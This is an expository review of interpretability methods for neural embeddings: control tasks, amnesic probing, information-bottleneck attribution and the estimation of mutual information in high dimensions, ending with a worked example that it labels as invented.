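Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had earlier asked whether a successful probe reads a property from the embedding or learns the task itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognizing words and memorizing their labels. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

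On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer added only 0.1 points on the real task but greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorize, so the more flexible probe's accuracy is weaker evidence of how ELMo represents grammar.

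Pimentel and colleagues objected in 2020 that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) replied that randomizing the labels and randomizing the embeddings are equivalent controls. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier scored 74.5% on a control task. This made the probe look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether a control score reflects only the probe, since the embeddings may also help predict random labels.

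Researchers still use control tasks, but now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether patching a hidden state from the model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position.

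All 50 probes beat this control. Their AUROC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was higher by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same feature, because a control task changes the labels, not the network.

### Removing the information

Preventing a reasoning model from writing "Wait" tests whether the word matters. To test whether a property inside an embedding matters, researchers can remove it and see whether the model's output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT:

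1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Delete the directions that the probe uses from every embedding.
3. Repeat until a new linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered embeddings to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.
5. Delete the same number of random directions as a control.

In this test, on BERT's last layer, the model could see the word it had to predict. The results in percent were:

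| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The probe identified the start of a phrase much better than the 59% it could get by always giving the more common answer, yet removing that information did not reduce the model's accuracy. Removing the part of speech reduced accuracy by 32 points, far more than the random control did. For grammatical relations, the control shows that most of the drop came from deleting so many directions (738 of 768).

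The phrase result applies only to the last layer. When the researchers hid the word from BERT and removed information about phrase starts from earlier layers instead, accuracy fell most at layers 5 and 7. The model may therefore have used this information before the last layer, where it looked irrelevant.

Removal has other limitations. It deletes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers sometimes recovered the property. It can also delete other features correlated with the property. If a network stores two copies of the same information and uses both, deleting either one may change nothing, and a researcher who tested them separately would then conclude that neither matters.

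The deletion method has improved since 2020. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the experiments with two methods that disturb the rest of the embedding less. Mean projection removes the differences between the average embeddings of the classes, and LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents any linear probe from recovering the property. Both methods passed the comparison with random deletion in two settings, while the original method did not. So some of the damage in older amnesic experiments may have come from the deletion method rather than from the loss of the property.

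Experiments on newer models continue to find differences between what a probe can read and what affects the output:

- Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects whether a language model's statements are true. They split the model's activations into separate features and changed them. The features that pointed most nearly in the probe's direction weren't necessarily the ones that affected the model's behaviour.
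- In Chameleon-7B, which handles images and text, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a direction that a probe could read throughout layers 0 to 15. Changing the activations along it had its largest effect at layer 5. Probe accuracy was perfect there, but it was also high at layers where the intervention did much less.
- *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, linear probes could read the count from the parts of the image with objects, but changing those embeddings had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly and the changes did affect the answer.

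Attribution is harder in the middle layers of the counting models. Each embedding there may represent a single object, with the model adding up the objects later. No single embedding would contain the total yet, so an embedding could contribute to the count even if its low score for "the count" is accurate. Low MI or usable information in one embedding therefore doesn't show that the embedding is unused.

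### Restricting the information with noise

Information-bottleneck attribution combines an intervention with a measurement in bits. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, applied it to networks that classify photographs. For each activation R in one intermediate layer, they substitute

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as R. If λ is 1, the activation passes unchanged, and if λ is 0, only noise gets through. The method adjusts λ at every position to keep the classification accurate while letting as little information through as possible. Positions that still pass information appear bright on a map of the image.

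This noise, unlike measurement noise, reaches the later layers. If the network still recognizes a monkey after noise has replaced the tree behind it, the tree wasn't necessary for recognition. Adding noise only to a saved copy of the activations could not show this.

The exact I(R;Z) is too hard to compute, since it requires the overall distribution of Z. Schulz and colleagues replace that distribution with a simple one, Q, in which every coordinate is Gaussian and independent of the others:

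I(R;Z) = E[KL(P(Z|R) ‖ Q)] − KL(P(Z) ‖ Q)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so dropping the last term gives an upper bound on the MI. The bound holds even if the activations aren't Gaussian or independent, though departures from Q make it looser. For one Gaussian activation at λ = 0.5, the bound is 0.443 nats and the true MI is 0.347.

But the bound needs three other conditions. The noise must be Gaussian and independent across coordinates, which the researcher can ensure. The calculation must use the amount of noise the network actually receives. The result must be averaged over images, because the dropped term is an average and the inequality can fail for a single image. The numbers on one image's map are therefore not strict upper bounds, although a position with λ = 0 passes none of its own activation.

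One published value raises a question about the second condition. Before any adjustment, λ is 0.993 everywhere, and the formula gives 5.0 nats per coordinate (7.2 bits), but the paper reports 2.500. The result would be exactly 2.500 nats if the noise variance were (1 − λ) times the variance of R instead of (1 − λ)² times. If the network received the noise in the published equation, the reported figure is half what it should be and is not an upper bound. This error would not affect positions that pass no information.

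The amount of information also depends on β, the penalty for letting information through. Schulz and colleagues tested two versions on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 76.0% accuracy. One adjusts λ separately for each image, and the other trains a second network to choose λ from the activations. Here k is the number of coordinates in the layer:

| β | Reported information per coordinate, adjusted for each image | Accuracy, adjusted for each image | Accuracy, λ chosen by second network |
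|---|---|---|---|
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100% | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% | 30.2% |

With the noise adjusted for each image, the classifier is more accurate at the two lower values of β than it was without noise, but much less accurate at 100/k. Schulz and colleagues explain that the method suppresses evidence for wrong answers, and that at 100/k it also discards evidence for the right one. The method can raise accuracy because it adjusts λ to favour the target class, so the pattern of noise carries information about the answer. The second network doesn't receive the label, and its noise reduces accuracy in all three rows. The maps adjusted for each image show which parts of the image are enough to produce a chosen answer, but these may not be the parts that led the original network to its answer.

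Those maps locate objects well. With ResNet-50, 62% of the highest-scoring pixels in photographs with a marked object fell inside the object's box, compared with at most 47% for the other methods tested. But a position in an intermediate layer also reflects the pixels around it, so information from a dark area of the map can still reach the output through neighbouring positions.

Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the original network may use information from an area that scores zero. If a photograph shows two monkeys, the method may keep one and replace the other with noise, because one is enough for the right answer. The second monkey then scores zero, which correctly shows that it was unnecessary, but the original network may have relied on both.

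## When an estimate can support a claim

An MI estimate for wide embeddings is easiest to trust when the embeddings are related through only a few dimensions. Suppose two embeddings have 500 coordinates each but are related only through ten quantities, such as the size and position of an object that both encode. A critic that learns to compute those ten quantities can ignore everything else. The researcher then needs only enough examples to measure the relationship between two sets of ten numbers instead of two sets of 500.

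A label with C classes has at most C − 1 relevant dimensions. The probabilities that an embedding implies for the classes capture everything it reveals about the label, and C − 1 numbers specify them. For a yes-or-no property, one number is enough. But that number may be a complicated function of every coordinate, and the researcher has to find that function from the sample.

### The same information in more dimensions

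Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman tested this idea in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. They drew pairs of correlated Gaussian vectors and passed the two vectors in each pair through separate fixed random networks, each with 500 outputs. They kept the true MI at 2.77 nats (4 bits) and spread it over 10, 100 or 500 underlying dimensions.

| Underlying dimensions | Correlation in each | Fewest samples that could reveal any dependence | Estimate from InfoNCE |
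|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 2 | Close to the true MI with a few hundred samples |
| 100 | 0.23 | About 550 | Only part of the MI, even with about 100,000 samples |
| 500 | 0.11 | About 18,000 | Far too low, even with about 100,000 samples |

The third column comes from their formula for a linear version of the problem, where detection requires more than K(1 − ρ)²/(2ρ²) samples for K dimensions with correlation ρ. An accurate estimate needs more data than this minimum. For weak correlations, the minimum grows with the square of K, because extra dimensions add noise and spread the same total information across more dimensions.

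### A protocol that can report failure

Abdelaleem and colleagues combine several checks into a procedure for critic-based estimators:

1. Train a critic that reduces each embedding to k numbers, and compute the MI after every pass through the data, on both the training examples and held-out ones.
2. Find the pass at which the held-out estimate is highest, and record the training estimate from that pass.
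3. Increase k until the estimate stops rising.
4. Repeat the measurement on random subsets that don't overlap: two halves, three thirds and so on, up to ten tenths.
5. Plot the average estimate against the number of subsets. If the points lie close to a straight line, extend the line to zero subsets, which corresponds to unlimited data.
6. If the points curve too much, drop the smallest subsets and try again. If only five or fewer divisions remain, report that the estimate is unreliable.

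The straight line is reasonable because the leading bias of many estimators is proportional to 1/N, so it grows in proportion to the number of subsets. Dividing the data into five subsets, for example, makes that bias five times as large. The scatter around the line gives an interval for the final estimate.

Using the training estimate in step 2 is unusual. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the held-out estimate tends to be too low because the critic was fitted to other examples. They assume that the critic is already close to the ideal one. Using the training estimate also gives up a safeguard, because the average InfoNCE estimate on fresh data can't exceed the true MI, but the training estimate can.

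In the test with ten underlying dimensions, the procedure gave 2.84 ± 0.14 nats from 256 samples, which agrees with the true value of 2.77. With 16,384 samples it gave 2.56 ± 0.07, a narrower interval that misses the true value. The interval measures the scatter of the estimates, so it doesn't show a bias that remains as the sample grows. Most other methods did much worse on the same data. KSG returned between 0.7 and 1.9 nats, and the two versions of MINDE returned 91 and 285 with the larger sample. GAN-DIME, another critic-based estimator, came close with the larger sample, at 2.43 nats, but returned only 0.79 from 256 samples.

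The straight-line test can also give the wrong verdict. Among the tasks that Czyż and colleagues designed are Gaussian data twisted into spirals, with a true MI of 1.02 nats. Abdelaleem and colleagues tried critics with 16 and 256 units in each hidden layer:

| Dimensions of each variable | Small critic (nats) | Verdict | Large critic (nats) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 ± 0.04 | Reliable | 0.99 ± 0.05 | Reliable |
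| 5 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | Reliable | 1.04 ± 0.08 | Unreliable |

The procedure accepted both of the small critic's estimates, which were about a third too low, and rejected an accurate one. The paper claims that the procedure flags the small critic on these tasks, but its results don't support this. A critic that can't represent a spiral may converge smoothly on the wrong answer, and extrapolation only shows the value its estimates are approaching. The paper acknowledges this limitation elsewhere.

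### Images and pretrained features

Abdelaleem and colleagues also tested pairs of distorted handwritten digits that shared only their class. With 16,384 pairs of 784-pixel images, they estimated the mutual information at 2.17 ± 0.08 nats, against a true value of 2.30. The curve suggested that fewer than about 4,000 pairs would give too low an estimate.

Estimates for color photographs needed more data. When the researchers trained an image network and critic together, the estimates were still rising at about 100,000 pairs. When they used a pretrained image network and trained only the critic's final part, the estimates soon levelled off, at about 2.1 nats for 10 classes and 2.8 nats for 100 classes. The pretrained network had already learned from other data which features matter, so the critic had less to learn.

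The pretrained features are functions of the photographs, so by the data processing inequality their MI can't exceed that of the photographs. These plateaus can therefore only set a minimum for the photographs' MI, though Abdelaleem and colleagues treat them as upper limits.

### Compressing before estimating

The same inequality applies to any method that compresses embeddings before measuring their MI. If the compression loses part of the dependence, the true MI is lower between the compressed variables than between the originals.

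Compressing each embedding separately can discard what it shares with the other variable, because the directions that vary most may be unrelated to that variable. Suppose two embeddings have 768 coordinates each and share only one, which varies half as much as the others. Principal component analysis that keeps the 50 highest-variance directions of each will usually discard the shared coordinate, leaving the compressed embeddings independent.

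*Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* (Gowri, Lun and colleagues, 2024) proposes latent MI, a method that compresses the two variables jointly. One network reduces X to eight numbers, and another does the same for Y. Four more networks learn to reconstruct both X and Y from each compressed version. Because the compressed X has to help predict Y, training favours features that the two share. The researchers train these networks on half the data and apply KSG to the compressed versions of the other half, so memorized pairs can't inflate the estimate.

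One test of latent MI used Gaussian vectors in which between one and nine coordinates of X were correlated with coordinates of Y, and the rest were independent noise. With 2,000 samples, KSG, MINE and InfoNCE almost completely failed above 100 dimensions. Latent MI remained stable up to 5,000 dimensions, although it became less accurate as the number of shared coordinates grew. When every coordinate was shared, it had no advantage over the other estimators.

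The signal in these tests was easier to find than the width suggests, because each shared component was a single coordinate. A correlation of 0.87 carries 0.693 nats (1 bit). With 1,000 training samples, even the largest chance correlation among the 25 million pairs of coordinates would usually be below 0.2. A signal spread thinly over thousands of coordinates would not stand out in this way.

On the random-network data with 16,384 samples, Abdelaleem and colleagues estimated only 1.1 nats with latent MI, when the true value was 2.77. If they used the method's default setting, it reduced the data to eight numbers, although the relationship had ten dimensions. That can explain only part of the gap, because eight of the ten dimensions would still carry 2.2 nats.

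The training objective can also fail to capture a strong dependence. In the earlier example, Y is X with its sign flipped at random half the time, so the prediction of Y from X with the lowest squared error is always zero. Learning to predict Y therefore does not require the networks to keep X.

A lower bound can support a claim that an embedding contains at least a certain amount of information. It can't show that information is absent, or that one layer contains less than another, because the compression may have lost more from the layer with the lower result. The bound applies only to the true MI of the compressed variables, and an estimate of that MI can still be too high.

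### How many dimensions do two variables share?

*Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* uses MI to count the dimensions that two variables share. It defines the task-relevant dimension as the smallest number of values that each variable can be reduced to without losing MI.

The measured dimension depends on the critic. A separable critic reduces each variable to k numbers and scores a pair by multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. For Gaussian data with four shared dimensions, its estimate levelled off at k = 5. For a mixture of eight clusters with one underlying dimension, it needed k to be far larger than 1. The paper proposes a hybrid critic that instead passes both sets of k numbers to a small network, and this critic gave the correct dimension in both cases.

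To avoid training a critic for every k, the paper trains one with a large k and examines how its two sets of outputs vary together. If σᵢ is the strength of their relationship in direction i, the effective dimension is (Σσᵢ)²/Σσᵢ². Four equally strong directions give 4, while strengths of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 give about 2.6 because weaker directions count for less. On synthetic data, the estimate was accurate with about 1,000 samples, as long as the signal in each dimension was strong enough to detect.

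This does not independently confirm that the dependence is low-dimensional. Suppose one pair of dimensions carries 1 nat of MI and 200 others carry 0.005 nats each, for a total of 2 nats. By the formula for linear problems, detecting the 200 weak pairs requires at least 8,100 samples. With 5,000, a critic would detect only one dimension and its estimate would level off at about 1 nat, half the true MI. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the dependence is one-dimensional.

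Canonical correlation analysis can check for shared dimensions without a critic. The researcher finds the most strongly correlated directions in half the data, measures their correlations in the other half, and counts how many exceed those from shuffled pairs. This detects only linear relationships, and it can miss weak ones for the same reason a critic does. No finite sample can rule out the presence of many very weak dependences. The best evidence that there are few shared dimensions therefore comes from outside the estimate, such as from an experimental design in which only the class of an image is shared.

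### Why some tests succeed and others fail

An estimate can be poor even when the dependence is one-dimensional. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues planted signals along a single direction in artificial embeddings, and critics recovered less than 30% of the signals' MI.

| Test | Width | True MI (nats) | Result from critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random networks, Abdelaleem and colleagues | 500 | 2.77 | 2.84 from 256 samples |
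| Photograph embeddings, Foresti and colleagues | 512 | Several known values | Accuracy not harmed by the width |
| Protein embeddings, Gowri and colleagues | 1,024 | 0 to 0.69 | Almost always near zero |
| Planted signals, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues | 4,096 and 5,120 | 0.35 and 0.59 | 10–29% of the true MI |

Sample size alone can't explain the pattern, because the planted-signal tests had 7,352 training examples and the random-network test succeeded with 256. The strength of the signal in each dimension can't explain it either, because the planted signals had correlations of 0.71 and 0.83 with the best direction in the embedding, compared with 0.65 for each underlying dimension in the random-network test. However, the total MI was lower in the planted-signal tests, so finding the signal would have improved the critic's training objective by less.

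Nuisance dimensions are a more likely explanation, because both tests were high-dimensional but only one contained unrelated noise. In the random-network test, ten numbers determined all 500 coordinates of each vector, and nearly every coordinate helped the critic. In the planted-signal test, noise of equal strength filled every direction of the embedding, and at the lower gain the signal made up about 0.02% of the total variance at 4,096 dimensions.

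Gowri and colleagues isolated this effect in a simpler experiment. They kept one correlated pair of coordinates with an MI of 0.693 nats and added independent coordinates. With up to 10,000 samples, KSG could no longer estimate the MI to within 0.07 nats of the true value once the data reached 13 dimensions. MINE reached this point at 25 dimensions and InfoNCE at 37.

The photograph embeddings also contain variation unrelated to class, but critics still worked well with 512 dimensions, probably because the classes form well-separated clusters. At the lower gain, however, the standard deviation along the planted signal's direction was only 1.4 times that along any other direction.

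*A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) found critic-based estimators "unexpectedly accurate" on sentence embeddings from BERT and two related models. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) used the same benchmark, with true mutual information between 1.4 and 6.9 nats. One estimator in that paper did well on Gaussian data but worse on digits and film reviews, so success on Gaussian vectors doesn't always carry over to text.

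We can't tell from these studies how much each factor matters, because the successful and unsuccessful tests differ in width, total MI, the amount of unrelated variation, the critic's design and whether the shared variable is a class or a continuous number. The results from the control critic don't resolve this, because it received the planted signal's direction but its input also had only one dimension. A better experiment would start with the photograph embeddings and change one factor at a time, for example by adding noise coordinates or shrinking the distance between classes.

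### What each check detects

Because nobody can predict from the width alone whether an estimator will work, researchers have to test it on data like their own. Each of these checks catches some errors and misses others:

| Check | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled baseline | Information reported where there is none | Estimates that are too low |
| Planted signal at the same width and sample size | Failure to recover a known dependence | Failure on a real dependence of a different shape |
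| Sweep of noise levels, bins or bandwidths | Conclusions that depend on one setting | Errors common to all settings |
| Sample-size extrapolation | Bias that shrinks with more data | A critic too simple for the relationship |
| Repeated seeds and runs | Randomness in training and differences between computers | Bias that every run shares |
| Second estimator family | Errors specific to one method | Errors common to both |
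| Intervention on the network | Information that the output doesn't depend on | Information stored twice, or damage to other features |

The planted signal should be about as strong as the effect in the claim, because an estimator that recovers a 2-nat signal may still miss one of 0.2 nats. Planting the same signal in every layer or model under comparison also helps, since different recovery rates would create a false ranking.

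*MVP-LAM* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how several checks can support one claim. The researchers trained a model to turn short video clips into codes that describe a robot's actions. To compare these codes with those from earlier models, they estimated MI with the true actions using KSG, MINE and the Barber–Agakov estimator, which measures how well a network predicts the actions. They used four random seeds and also trained a linear probe. Robot-control models pretrained on the new codes then outperformed several others in simulation.

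The probe and the simulations are good evidence that the new codes are more useful. The claim that they have 62% more MI than an earlier model's codes needs more evidence, because the ratio is accurate only if both MI estimates are. Before applying KSG, the researchers projected the codes to 256 dimensions, still far more than the ten or so at which such methods often become unreliable.

### The protein checklist

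Rahimimovassagh and colleagues turned their audit into a checklist for claims about which orders of interaction a protein model retains:

1. Re-pair the examples so that none keeps its own partner, and use the resulting estimates to set a minimum score that counts as dependence.
2. Check for shortcuts by comparing a critic trained on all subsets of positions together with critics trained on each subset separately.
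3. Measure how much the result varies between critic seeds, between complete runs and between ways of re-pairing the examples.
4. Repeat the analysis with at least three independent combinations of seed and run.
5. Evaluate each trained critic with at least two ways of re-pairing.
6. Report a difference between orders only if it survives all these tests.

The first point needs a separate calculation for each estimator. In the audit, the minimum score was 0.008 nats for MINE and 0.038 for InfoNCE.

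None of the list's six points requires a planted signal, although the paper's conclusion recommends testing whether a known signal can be recovered. This gap is important because the critics in the planted-signal tests were stable between seeds, so an estimator could pass all six points and still give values several times too low. The list also omits a second estimator family and any intervention on the protein model. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues note that they derived the list from a single protein dataset.

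### An invented claim

Suppose that researchers study a language model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings and claim that layer 20 contains more information than layer 10 about whether a statement is true. They use 5,000 statements, half of them true, so the most either layer can contain is 0.693 nats. Every result in this example is invented. A critic gives these estimates:

| Measurement | Layer 10 (nats) | Layer 20 (nats) |
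|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 statements | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Shuffled baseline | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Planted signal with a true MI of 0.337 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Added noise, 10% of each coordinate's standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Subsets of 2,500 statements | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Subsets of 1,250 statements | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Standard deviation over five seeds and three runs | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The shuffled baseline shows that the critic isn't producing spurious information. Moderate noise barely changes the estimates, and the gap of 0.13 nats is large compared with the variation between seeds and runs. Researchers who ran only these checks would probably publish the claim.

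A planted-signal test undermines the claim that layer 20 carries more information than layer 10. The researchers generate Gaussian data with the same principal components as each layer and add an equally informative signal to both datasets. The critic recovers 36% of the signal for layer 10 and 56% for layer 20. Dividing the original estimates by these fractions gives about 0.59 and 0.60 nats, so the shape of the embeddings could account for the whole gap between the original estimates. The correction is rough because the critic may recover a different share of a stronger signal.

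The sample-size test also fails. If the bias were proportional to 1/N, the second doubling of the sample would add half as much to the estimate as the first. For layer 10, the first doubling adds 0.06 nats and the second adds 0.07. The estimates are still rising and are not linear in 1/N, so the researchers cannot use a straight line to extrapolate them.

They also train a linear classifier on each layer, and both classifiers label 95% of held-out statements correctly. By Fano's inequality, that accuracy requires at least 0.49 nats of mutual information, so the critic's estimates were too low by at least 0.28 nats for layer 10 and 0.15 nats for layer 20.

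Finally, they remove the information that a linear classifier can extract and let the model continue. Removal at layer 10 lowers the model's accuracy at judging statements from 90% to 88%, and removal at layer 20 lowers it to 61%. Removing random directions lowers accuracy by at most one point. The small effect at layer 10 doesn't prove that the information there is unused, because later layers may reconstruct it from other features.

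The researchers can now claim that both layers contain at least 0.49 nats of information about whether a statement is true. They can also claim that the model's judgments depend much more on the linearly readable part at layer 20, but not that layer 20 contains more information.
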